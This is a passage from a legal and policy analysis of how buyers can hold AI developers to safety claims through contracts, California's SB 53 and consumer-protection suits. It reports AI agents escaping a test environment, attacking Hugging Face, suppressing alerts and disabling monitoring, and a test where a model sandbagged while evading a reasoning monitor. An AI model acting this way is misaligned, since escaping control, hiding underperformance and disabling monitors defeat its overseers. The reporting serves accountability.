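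Under the June draft, an agency could suspend a model until the vendor had dealt with performance problems. Now it can suspend a model "at any time", without having to prove a breach or even a fault. Suspension can stop a leak, but it doesn't compensate the agency for the damage. The agency's order should also state whether the agency must keep paying while the model is suspended.

If the government terminates a contract for cause, the contractor may have to pay decommissioning costs, which are the costs of taking the system out of use. GSA capped these at 25% of the value of the affected order, or $1.5 million on a $6 million order. The March draft had no cap, but the contractor owed these costs only if the agency ended the contract because the model violated the administration's "unbiased AI principles". FedScoop's account of the final clause does not mention that restriction. If GSA has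 dropped it, a contractor could also owe the costs after breaching a notice duty. The cap applies only to the cost of removing the system, and an agency seeking compensation for leaked patient records would need another basis for its claim.

A contractor must pass the relevant duties down to any subcontractor that handles government data while designing, developing, deploying or running the model. A developer that hosts the model itself receives the hospital's letters, so it takes on these duties. If the contractor instead downloads an open-weight model, whose trained weights anyone can copy, and runs it on its own servers, the developer never handles the data. It then has no duties under the clause, even if the agency chose the model because of the developer's system card. Where the duties do flow down, the agency can normally enforce them only against the contractor.

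The clause may also help an agency prove what went wrong. MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that a system that works through intermediate steps, such as searching files or using tools, must make a summary of the recorded steps available to the government. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) lists a 90-day preservation requirement for security incidents. A private hospital on standard terms might have to sue to get similar records.

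### The notice periods

FedScoop and Legal 500 between them report these deadlines:

| Event | Contractor's deadline |
|---|---|
| Material change, such as adding or replacing a language model | At least 30 calendar days before the change, in writing |
| Change that materially increases bias, weakens safety guardrails or behavioural constraints, or makes outputs less accurate or truthful | 7 calendar days |
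| Developer decides to retire a model | 5 business days after the developer's own notice |
| Material violation of the clause | 72 hours after the contractor actually knows of it |
| Security incident that may affect government data | 72 hours after discovery, then daily updates |

Separate rules apply to emergency changes. When a developer retires a model, the contractor must also use its best efforts to give the agency access to the successor.

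The 30-day notice gives an agency time to read a replacement model's card and test the model before any patient's letter reaches it.

### System cards, warranties and safety frameworks

In the March draft, GSA named system cards only as an example of existing documents that a contractor might have to hand over on request to show compliance. It did not require new tests, set minimum content for the cards or make the contractor warrant their accuracy. The only framework it cited was the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government guide, and it did not mention developers' own safety frameworks.

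The final clause still lets the government ask for documentation and testing methods connected with the unbiased AI principles, according to FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’*. Neither FedScoop's nor Legal 500's description of the final text mentions system cards, safety frameworks or a warranty of their contents. If the clause does omit cards, that would make little practical difference, because the White House memo already requires agencies to request a model, system or data card. Either way, an agency that wants to hold a vendor to a figure in a card has to write that figure into its order.

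### Enforcing a safeguard without the card

The seven-day notice is more useful to an agency worried about safety. Suppose the agency with the $6 million order bought its assistant through a GSA contract. The developer monitors the assistant for misaligned behaviour and describes this monitoring in the system card. On 1 March, the developer turns it off for health customers to save money but doesn't update the card.

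A private hospital on OpenAI's terms would have to argue that the card was part of the "Documentation". The agency doesn't need that argument, but it has to show that the monitoring was a safety guardrail, that switching it off materially weakened the guardrail, and that the contractor didn't give notice in time. The card is still useful as evidence, with a date, that the monitoring once ran, but the agency could rely on a technical manual or an engineer's email instead.

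If the contractor gives notice by 8 March, the agency can suspend the assistant the same day and refuse to resume using it until the monitoring is back. The March draft required the contractor to explain in the notice what had changed, why, how it had evaluated the change, and any new limitations. GSA should have kept that requirement, because a hospital would learn very little from a bare statement that "some safeguards have changed".

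If the contractor knows about the change and says nothing, it has broken the contract. That silence may itself be a material violation, which the contractor would have to report within 72 hours. The agency could then threaten to terminate for cause. A contractor with a $6 million order at stake has good reason to ask the developer to restore the monitoring, even though the contract did not require the developer to run it.

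The vendor may still weaken a safeguard as long as it gives notice, even if the notice comes after the change. In the March draft, the seven days ran from when the contractor identified the change, so the assistant could have read letters unmonitored for a week or more. An agency that wants advance warning should state in its order that the planned removal of a named safeguard counts as a material change, which requires 30 days' notice.

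The word "materially" will also cause arguments. Anthropic, for example, considers the less restrictive filters on Fable 5.2 just as robust as the old ones. If Anthropic is right, it has removed false alarms without weakening the filters, so no notice would be due. An agency could reasonably disagree, but it would need test results to support its view.

The duty also arises only when something changes. If the monitoring had never covered health customers, the card would have been false from the start, but the contractor would have had no change to report. The agency would need to rely on the False Claims Act or a warranty it had negotiated. Changes in a developer's wider policy may also fall outside the clause. For example, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training, it did not alter the guardrails on any product an agency was using.

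A private hospital can still ask for the same sentence in its own contract. A vendor that already gives federal agencies seven days' notice would find it hard to claim it cannot give the same notice to other customers.

### What industry wanted changed

Contractors objected most strongly to answering for models they don't control. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) explain that most contractors integrate or use somebody else's model, so they can't guarantee that it is politically neutral or stop its developer's staff from reading what customers submit. The June draft also required a contractor to certify, within 30 days of winning a contract, whether anyone had configured the model to comply with foreign rules. The coalition said developers typically don't share this information with downstream customers.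 BSA, a software industry group, likewise thought that companies providing services based on language models would probably be unable to comply.

GSA partly accommodated them. Contractors must now make "best efforts" to vet their subcontractors, and may rely on subcontractors' signed statements and existing security certificates as evidence. They need only make "reasonable efforts" to ensure that a model is accurate and objective. In June, GSA had tied flow-down to four roles in the supply chain, such as developer and operator. Flow-down now depends on whether a company handles government data, as the chip maker Nvidia had urged: "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." Developers that never handle government data therefore no longer have to accept flow-down terms, which eases the concern of PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, that companies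 could not make the developers of open-weight models accept them.

The coalition had also asked for a safe harbour that would protect contractors from liability if they failed to comply because a model's developer refused to cooperate. Legal 500 notes that contractors remain responsible even when they do not control the model. This is hard on a small reseller, which may have no influence over OpenAI or Google. But under the coalition's proposal, a developer could have defeated the clause by refusing to answer questions, leaving the agency with no one to hold responsible. The contractor can at least choose another model, raise its price or decline to bid.

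ACT's main complaint was about the government's tests. Under the June draft, agencies had to disclose their methods only if they used the results to terminate a contract, so a company might not learn what the test was until it was about to lose the contract. The draft required notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but set no minimum time for the fix. ACT accepted that agencies have a reason to keep exact tests secret, since developers could otherwise build models just to pass them. It asked instead for a general description of the benchmarks at signing, which seems a fair compromise.

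GSA removed most of the wording on unbiased AI principles, which had worried ACT and many others, but kept the right to test for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told FedScoop that she doesn't know exactly what that phrase means. GSA also strengthened the right to suspend, contrary to what vendors wanted. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, welcomed this change because AI tools "can often behave in unexpected ways".

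Vendors also argued that the clause conflicts with the rules for commercial purchases, under which the government tries to buy on terms close to those ordinary customers get. JD Supra's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* describes the March draft as a departure from GSA's roughly decade-long effort to match commercial software terms. The coalition proposed that the clause override a vendor's terms only on the security, integrity and confidentiality of government data. GSA clarified how the clause fits with its other standard terms but left the override as broad as before.

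Agencies would have lost a lot under the narrower override. A safeguard against misaligned behaviour is not obviously a matter of data security, so a vendor could have argued that its right to update the service took precedence over the seven-day notice.

Vendors will get another chance to make these arguments. GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, which lets the agency depart from its published purchasing regulation for a whole group of contracts before amending the regulation. Formal rulemaking will follow, with a full period for public comment, according to *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026), GSA's governing memo on these deviations. Until then, the deviation stays in force unless GSA withdraws it.

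The clause has applied to new GSA solicitations since 19 October. Contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts, but only "with appropriate consideration", which means the vendor must get something in return. Agencies with older contracts may therefore have to bargain for the seven-day notice.

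## OpenAI's system cards measured against its framework in California

Since the start of 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required the largest AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. Frameworks normally lack this legal force, but only the state's attorney general can seek a penalty when a developer breaks one. In February, The Midas Project, the watchdog group that noticed xAI's missed deadline, accused OpenAI of breaking a rule whose wording OpenAI called ambiguous. In September, it complained that OpenAI's recent system cards leave out the risk tiers in its framework. The card for GPT-6 Astra does leave them out, but OpenAI never quite promised to publish them.

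### What SB 53 requires

The law applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties fall on "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A hospital that only uses a model has no duties under the law. The full text is in AGORA's archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

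SB 53 concerns catastrophic risk, which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A leak of one hospital's patient records falls far short of this, so the attorney general would probably struggle to bring a case under SB 53 over a false prompt injection figure.

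A large developer must publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards it then applies and its use of outside assessors. Legislators did not set the thresholds or specify how strong the safeguards should be. The developer must review the framework every year and may change it, but must publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

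The developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report has to summarise the developer's catastrophic risk assessments under its framework, their results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps it took to follow the framework. The developer may put all of this in a system card. This requirement is the most useful part of the law for buyers, because they can compare the report with the framework.

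SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, about how a developer manages that risk, and about a large developer's compliance with its framework. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The exemption doesn't cover a breach of the framework itself, so a developer that honestly misread its own rules could still owe a penalty.

Penalties depend on severity and can reach $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for them. Employees who work on the risk of serious incidents may report violations to the attorney general, and can go to court if the developer retaliates. Customers get no comparable right, although the law leaves their contracts and other legal claims intact. A customer might try California's Unfair Competition Law, which sometimes lets people who lost money through an unlawful business practice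 sue even if the statute that was violated doesn't let them sue directly. The state's Supreme Court allowed such a case in *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013). But the customer could win at most an injunction and the return of money paid, and California courts have been wary of companies using this law in disputes over business contracts.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, places similar duties on large developers and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It also leaves enforcement to the state's attorney general, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

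### GPT-5.3-Codex and the "high" cyber rating

In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework, the company's main policy on severe risks. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework requires special safeguards for models with high cyber risk, meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released Codex without these safeguards.

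According to Nolan, the cyber rating alone triggers the framework's safeguards. In the Codex system card, however, OpenAI wrote that the extra safeguards are needed only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI believed Codex lacked that ability, so it concluded that the safeguards were not required. It told Fortune that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", that the card clarified what it meant, and that it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

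OpenAI's reading makes some practical sense. A model that can write an attack but soon loses track of a long task is less likely to cause harm on its own than one that can work unsupervised for days. OpenAI also kept to this reading in the Astra card, published seven months later. There it explains that the Preparedness Framework requires safeguards even for internal use because of Astra's cyber capabilities "and ability to act autonomously". But OpenAI wrote this after the dispute had begun, so it is weak evidence of what the framework meant in February.

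Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said he did not find the documents ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that even if they were, OpenAI should have clarified them before releasing the model. This second argument is hard to answer because SB 53 lets a developer change its framework and publish the new text up to 30 days later, so OpenAI could have added the autonomy condition openly with little effort. Instead it put its interpretation in a system card, where someone who had read only the framework would not have found it.

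The two sides also disagree about whether Codex lacked autonomy. OpenAI relied on proxy tests and the judgement of its own experts, and admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI wrote in May that, in other cases, it has sometimes treated a model as crossing a threshold because it could not rule this out. If it had applied the same caution to autonomy in February, Codex would have needed the safeguards even on OpenAI's own reading.

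If Nolan describes the framework accurately, the Midas Project has the better argument about its wording. A court might still hesitate to impose a large penalty over an unclear sentence, and SB 53 ties the amount to the severity of the violation. The dispute suggests that when a framework sets a condition for a safeguard, buyers should ask the developer before signing whether that condition is met and whether any others apply.

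### The risk tiers missing from the Astra card

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it now designates as its framework under SB 53. The framework divides severe risks into four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It defines three tiers of rising capability for each category except manipulation.

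The Midas Project alleged in September that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. Forlini's *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (2026) reports that OpenAI had assigned no tiers in its major releases since May: the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The complaint focuses on loss of control, where the missing tiers were awkward because OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a contained test environment.

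OpenAI again said it was confident it complied. It told Fortune that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, and that the newer document explains how its practices align with particular laws.

Anyone can check the complaint by comparing the framework with the system card. The table compares them for Astra, using the card as it stood on 20 October 2026.

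| Commitment in the Frontier Governance Framework | Evidence a reader would expect | What the Astra card contains |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable" | A tier for each category, or a reason for leaving it out | No tiers, and no mention of this framework |
| Cyber offence: three tiers | A tier | "Critical" under the Preparedness Framework, defined almost exactly like Tier 3 |
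| CBRN: three tiers | A tier | "High" for biological and chemical risk, defined much like Tier 2; no nuclear or radiological rating |
| Loss of control: three tiers, partly "exploratory" | A tier, or at least a conclusion about the risk | Many tests of alignment and monitoring; AI self-improvement rated below "High"; no overall rating |
| Harmful manipulation: no tiers yet; reliance on measures such as monitoring after release | A description of those measures | No section on influence operations or election interference |
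| Publish details of assessments at launch, in system cards "or in other reporting" | Methods and results | Detailed methods and results for cyber, biology, self-improvement and alignment |
| Release a model only if the remaining risk is acceptable | A decision, with reasons | A statement that leadership found the safeguards sufficient, with a summary of an internal report |

The tiers are missing, as The Midas Project says, but OpenAI promises to publish "details of these assessments", not the tiers themselves, and the phrase "where appropriate and practicable" lets it leave some risks without a tier. The Astra card has long sections on cyber and biological capabilities, which contradicts Forlini's claim that no section of the cards corresponds to any of the four categories.

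In those two areas, the omission mostly concerns labels. Astra meets the Critical cyber threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, and the wording of Tier 3 is nearly the same. A reader who knows both documents can translate one rating into the other.

For loss of control, by contrast, a reader has to work out the rating from raw results. A Tier 2 model has roughly the impact of an expert human on complex, sustained tasks, and it can "reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods", including monitoring of its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers. In one experiment in the card, OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read only the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared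 with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a separate sabotage test, a specialised monitor that could also see the model's actions caught almost every attempt.

These results suggest that Astra may be at or near Tier 2. OpenAI might reasonably answer that a model doesn't evade detection "reliably" if it evades one kind of monitor but not another. The card includes the tests but not OpenAI's conclusion.

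The strongest argument against OpenAI combines its framework with SB 53, which requires a summary of the results of assessments made under the framework. If OpenAI's staff assigned Astra a tier, that tier is one of those results and the company should have published it. If they did not, OpenAI has to explain why assigning a tier was not "appropriate and practicable". That would be difficult for cyber offence, where staff had already reached an equivalent finding. OpenAI has a better excuse for loss of control, since it says most of those tiers are still exploratory, but SB 53 expressly covers models that evade human control. Leaving harmful manipulation out of the card is probably no violation in California, because the law's definition of catastrophic risk does not include it.

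OpenAI could settle much of the dispute by pointing to a separate transparency report that contains the missing conclusions, but its reply to Fortune mentioned only its system cards and safety frameworks. Based on the published evidence, OpenAI probably has a minor compliance problem with its labels and a more serious one with loss of control.

The attorney general does not appear to have sought a penalty under SB 53 over either complaint, or against any other developer. In February the office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny investigations, so one may be under way. If a court counted each of the three releases as one violation, OpenAI would owe at most $3 million, far less than the developer risked in the earlier False Claims Act example.

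### How a buyer can use the comparison

A hospital's staff can make the same comparison before they buy, probably in a day or two. They should start with the framework that the developer names as its legal one. They should then copy out each sentence that makes a commitment, including qualifiers such as "where appropriate", and write down the evidence they would expect to find if the developer had kept it. They should read the system card only after that, because someone who reads it first will tend to accept whatever it contains as sufficient evidence.

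Buyers can also compare statements within a single card. In the Astra card's summary, OpenAI states that it monitors all tool use. Much later in the card, it explains that it doesn't apply this monitoring in the Chat Completions API, one of the interfaces through which software can reach its models. In another interface, some requests can trigger an alert, but the system can't automatically pause the conversation. A hospital whose software supplier uses either interface would get less protection than the summary suggests.

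The staff should ask the vendor about the gaps in writing, with questions such as "Which loss-of-control tier did you assign to this model, and when?" The vendor's reply is a representation made directly to the hospital. SB 53's ban on misleading statements about compliance is not limited to published documents, so a developer's false reply to one customer could violate it.

The hospital still can't sue under SB 53, but it can ask for a similar right in its contract. The contract could state: "The developer warrants that it complies, and will comply throughout the term, with California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, including the duty to follow its own published framework." A breach of the statute would then also be a breach of contract, and the hospital could act on it without waiting for the attorney general. Many contracts already contain a general promise to obey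 applicable laws, but a specific clause is safer because it clearly covers the developer's framework.

As with Anthropic's promise to pause training, the hospital would rarely have a loss to claim after a breach, so the contract should also let it leave and get a refund for the unused period. A hospital that paid $240,000 for a year and left after four months would get back $160,000 without proving harm.

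The warranty would also change whenever the developer changed its framework. A developer that weakens its framework and publishes the change on time still complies with SB 53, and the hospital might learn of the change a month late. The hospital therefore still needs a clause requiring advance notice. It could also ask to be told about serious safety incidents involving the model it uses. Developers must report these to the state within 15 days, but California exempts the reports from its public records law, so a customer can't obtain them through a records request.

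A reseller will be reluctant to vouch for OpenAI's compliance with a statute, and may promise only that it knows of no violation. A federal hospital faces a further gap, because SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body.

### The incentive to promise less

Under SB 53, a developer that breaks a precise promise can owe $1 million, but it would owe nothing if it had never made the promise and had still described its approach to each of the ten subjects. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that companies can choose their own rules and only have to follow them. Lawyers who review a framework before publication therefore have good reason to replace "will" with "may".

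OpenAI's newer framework contains plenty of such wording. For example, OpenAI writes that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts". The British government's AI Security Institute, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular and Gray Swan all tested Astra, and four private organisations tried to break its safeguards. But OpenAI could use none of them for its next model and still keep its promise.

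Having two frameworks adds to the problem. If the attorney general can penalise only breaches of the Frontier Governance Framework, a stricter rule in the Preparedness Framework is closer to a voluntary promise, and the Codex complaint, which concerned the Preparedness Framework, would be harder to bring today. The attorney general could argue that OpenAI says the two documents jointly set out its practices and refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how it makes release decisions. No court has settled the point, and nothing shows that OpenAI separated the documents to escape liability. A company that answers to regulators in both California and Europe has an ordinary reason to write one document for both.

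The incentive is also weaker than it appears. A penalty of $1 million is small for a company with revenue above $500 million, and OpenAI has committed to keeping its legal framework "state-of-the-art", so obviously weakening it would be embarrassing. Vague wording is also sometimes honest, since nobody yet knows how to measure a model's capacity for manipulation. But legislators could reduce the incentive by setting a minimum, such as requiring every large developer to publish a rating for each catastrophic risk or explain why it can't. Until they do, buyers can reward specific commitments with extra marks in a tender.

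## Lawsuits over safety and accuracy claims

Public authorities can sue a developer over a misleading safety claim even if the claim is not in any customer's contract. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, partly over what the company had said about its safeguards, and no court has yet ruled. Two earlier cases, against a seller of hospital software and a seller of school scanners, ended in settlements. These required more careful advertising and let some customers cancel their contracts, but provided no refunds.

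### What makes a claim deceptive

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, explained in a 1983 policy statement how it decides whether a claim is deceptive. The claim must be likely to mislead a customer who acts reasonably in the circumstances. It must also be material, meaning likely to affect what the customer buys or does. The FTC normally presumes that an express claim about a product is material. It does not have to prove that the seller meant to mislead anyone, or that any customer believed the claim and lost money.

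The FTC therefore has less to prove than the hospital would in a misrepresentation claim. It could bring a case over a system card without showing that any buyer had read it. An entire-agreement clause or a liability cap wouldn't stop the agency either, because it isn't a party to the contract. An honest mistake can also be deceptive under section 5, so lack of intent would have been no defence for OpenAI when it published incorrect HealthBench scores for Astra. However, the FTC would have had little reason to sue over an error that the company corrected within three weeks.

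The FTC judges a claim aimed at a particular group, such as a drug advertisement aimed at doctors, by its likely effect on a reasonable member of that group. A hospital's security staff probably understand that a 99.79% success rate in the developer's tests doesn't guarantee the same rate on the hospital's own mail, so the figure is less likely to mislead them than a member of the public. But the FTC also warns that accurate text may not remedy a false headline. The summary of the Astra card leaves out the exception to OpenAI's monitoring of tool use, which could raise this problem. OpenAI could argue that the engineers who choose between interfaces read as far as the exception, but the FTC could answer that the people who approve a purchase often read only the summary, which seems realistic for a document of that length.

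The FTC can also act against deceptive claims outside advertisements. It has brought dozens of cases against companies that broke promises in their privacy policies, which few customers read. In 2020 it accused the video-calling company Zoom of overstating its encryption, including in a compliance guide for health care customers. A false description of a safeguard in a system card would be similar. A safety framework is harder to challenge, since the developer usually qualifies its promises and keeps the right to change them. A company that openly changes its policy before it changes its conduct, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause training, has probably not deceived anyone about what it is doing now.

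Although lawyers call this consumer protection, it often covers organisations. In *FTC v. IFC Credit* (2008), a federal court in Illinois held that small businesses and non-profits could be consumers under the FTC Act. But only the FTC can enforce section 5, so a hospital that wants to sue needs a state statute, and these differ considerably. Texas lets businesses sue under its Deceptive Trade Practices Act only if they have less than $25 million in assets, which rules out most hospital groups. Florida counts any commercial entity as a consumer, but its courts do not award consequential damages under the statute, and these would make up most of a hospital's loss after a leak. A state's attorney general generally faces no such limits, and can act over claims made to a hospital group that is too big to sue for itself.

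### Pieces Technologies and its error rate

The closest precedent so far for a case over a system card is Texas's 2024 investigation of Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company that sells hospitals software for summarising patients' records and drafting clinical notes. Troutman Pepper (2024) reports that the company's website advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000, where a hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. According to the Texas Attorney General's Office, at least four major Texas hospitals were giving Pieces their patients' data in real time. The attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced on 18 September that his investigation had found the company's figures "likely inaccurate" and that they may have deceived hospitals.

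Pieces told HIPAA Journal, a health privacy publication, that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing", that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately, and that Paxton's press release misrepresented the settlement. No court decided who was right, so the case doesn't establish that the figure was false, but it shows that a state will apply its consumer law to a technical measurement that a company advertises to hospitals. The law firm Hogan Lovells makes the same point in *Texas AG uses consumer protection law*, noting that the company's customers were health care facilities.

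The settlement was an assurance of voluntary compliance, a written undertaking to the state. Pieces paid nothing, although the Texas statute allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024). It agreed to disclose known risks of error in its marketing, and to explain what its metrics mean and how it calculates them, according to State AG Report. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* notes that, instead of explaining a metric, Pieces may have an outside auditor substantiate it. The undertaking lasts five years, but Texas can end it after one year if Pieces asks. The reported terms do not give hospitals a refund or the right to end their contracts.

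A hospital can turn the settlement's terms into questions for its own vendors. The most useful question about an error rate is how many outputs the company checked. To show with 95% confidence that severe errors occur less than once in 100,000 summaries, a company would need to check about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries and find no severe errors. At two minutes each, a clinician would need 10,000 hours to check them. A company can save most of that time by having another model do the checking, but then the accuracy of its error rate depends on how well that model detects errors. The hospital should also ask what counts as "severe", because a narrow definition lowers the rate without making the software safer.

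### Evolv and the schools' right to cancel

Some customers did better in the FTC's case against Evolv Technologies, which sells security scanners that use AI to look for weapons. According to the FTC, schools made up half of Evolv's business, and more than 800 of them had its scanners. In November 2024 the agency alleged that Evolv had deceptively claimed its scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless personal items and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. In October 2022 a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. After the stabbing, school officials raised the scanners' sensitivity, and the false alarm rate rose to 50%.

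Evolv settled without admitting or denying the allegations. On 5 December 2024, a judge signed the order that accompanies the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024). Under the order, Evolv may make claims about accuracy, false alarms or "testing, or the results of any testing" only if the claims are not misleading and it already has good evidence for them. The evidence must come from tests or research that qualified people have conducted and evaluated objectively, using methods their profession accepts as reliable.

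An order with the same wording against an AI developer would apply to most figures in a system card that the developer used to promote a model. The developer might struggle to comply, because it often invents its own tests and the profession has not agreed on how to measure, for example, resistance to prompt injection. It could respond by publishing better evidence, or by publishing fewer results, which would leave buyers worse informed.

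The order also required Evolv to let some schools cancel their contracts. Eligible schools had signed between 1 April 2022 and 30 June 2023, and they had 60 days from receiving the notice to decide. A school that cancelled owed nothing more after the cancellation date except fees already due, but the order gave it no refund. Schools did not qualify if they had first run a pilot of at least 30 days, had bought 15 or more scanners, or had bought and installed more scanners after using their first ones for over 45 days. The FTC presumably thought that these schools had seen for themselves how the scanners performed, or were large enough to protect their own interests. A hospital that tests an AI assistant before signing could be excluded from a similar settlement, but it should still run the test because avoiding a bad purchase is worth more than a possible right to cancel.

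Baltimore's public schools signed a four-year, $5.46 million deal with Evolv in 2024, while the FTC was still investigating, according to Government Technology. That was too late to qualify to cancel. Assuming equal annual payments, cancelling after a year would have saved the schools about $4.1 million in future fees, but they would not have recovered the roughly $1.4 million already paid. Many customers seem to have stayed with Evolv. NYU Tandon's *Schools stick with Evolv after FTC action* describes strong loyalty among schools and venues.

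Evolv told the BBC that the FTC had not challenged the "fundamental effectiveness" of its technology and that the settlement included no monetary relief. The lack of monetary relief is only weak evidence that the allegations were minor, because the FTC sued under section 13(b) of the FTC Act, and the Supreme Court held in *AMG Capital Management* (2021) that courts cannot order refunds under that section. The agency can seek refunds in other ways, but they are slower and usually require more proof.

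### California's case against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of a closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI*. He sued in November under the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and for public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms or endangers a community.

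In *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured users and the public that it had appropriate safeguards throughout product development, including robust monitoring and secure test environments, and described its experimental testing as strictly controlled and constantly overseen. According to the state, these assurances misled "both OpenAI's customers and the public". The state alleges that OpenAI removed protections from models during experiments, missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

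In the complaint's introduction, the state refers generally to OpenAI's assurances and "internal policies" but does not name a system card or safety framework. The complaint's heading also does not cite SB 53, the state's law on safety frameworks. Bonta could still use SB 53 within his first claim, because breaking another law can be an "unlawful" practice. But he is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. That is the maximum penalty under the Unfair Competition Law, whereas SB 53 allows up to $1 million.

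There are good reasons to prefer the older Unfair Competition Law to SB 53. SB 53's ban on misleading statements covers only catastrophic risk and has a good-faith exemption. Under the older law, the state needs to show only that a statement was likely to deceive the public. Its penalties are smaller per violation, but they can add up. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over misleading information about the risks of its pelvic mesh implants. The penalty was only $1,250 per violation, but the company had distributed a great many misleading documents, including the instructions that came with the product. If a court treated each copy of a misleading safety document that reached a customer in the same way, a developer with thousands of business customers could owe far more than $1 million.

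Bonta also wants the court to stop the alleged violations and to make OpenAI return the money it gained through unfair practices and give up its profits from them. The Unfair Competition Law does not provide for damages, although NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) describes the money he seeks that way. Any customer who wanted compensation for a leak would have to bring a separate claim.

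The state's complaint says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK points out that these are incidents the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. NPR reports that OpenAI has also admitted it did not monitor its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. OpenAI has conceded some of the facts, but not that its public statements were misleading or that it broke the law.

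OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told NPR that California seemed to be targeting one company for a problem that all the major AI developers have found. He told the Associated Press that the company had since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He also said it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office, but the state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications.

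Pusateri is right that other developers have had similar incidents, and Anthropic and Meta have disclosed some. This may help OpenAI against the nuisance claim, in which the state argues that the danger of unsafe testing outweighs its social value. It is a poor answer to the claim about misleading statements, which depends on exactly what OpenAI told people about its own controls. OpenAI would do better to argue that words such as "robust" are too vague to mislead anyone, or that it did have the safeguards it described and they failed.

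Even a complete victory for California might not help the hospital much. The state accepts that OpenAI puts safeguards in its released models, and complains mainly about experiments inside the company. A finding that OpenAI misdescribed those experiments would not show that it misdescribed the hospital's referral-letter assistant. One allegation is more relevant to customers. According to the Associated Press, Bonta cites OpenAI's own October report that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A hospital that relies on the same kind of monitoring should ask OpenAI whether agents used by its customers could do the same.

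As in the Pentagon's case against Anthropic, the government is using a developer's own disclosures against it, which could discourage other companies from publishing bad news. But Bonta also accuses OpenAI of disclosing too little, and a company that stays silent after making reassuring statements may be in more trouble than one that corrects them. On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing such incidents, promising to err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*. If it later withholds a serious incident, an authority could cite that promise.

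### Other cases against OpenAI

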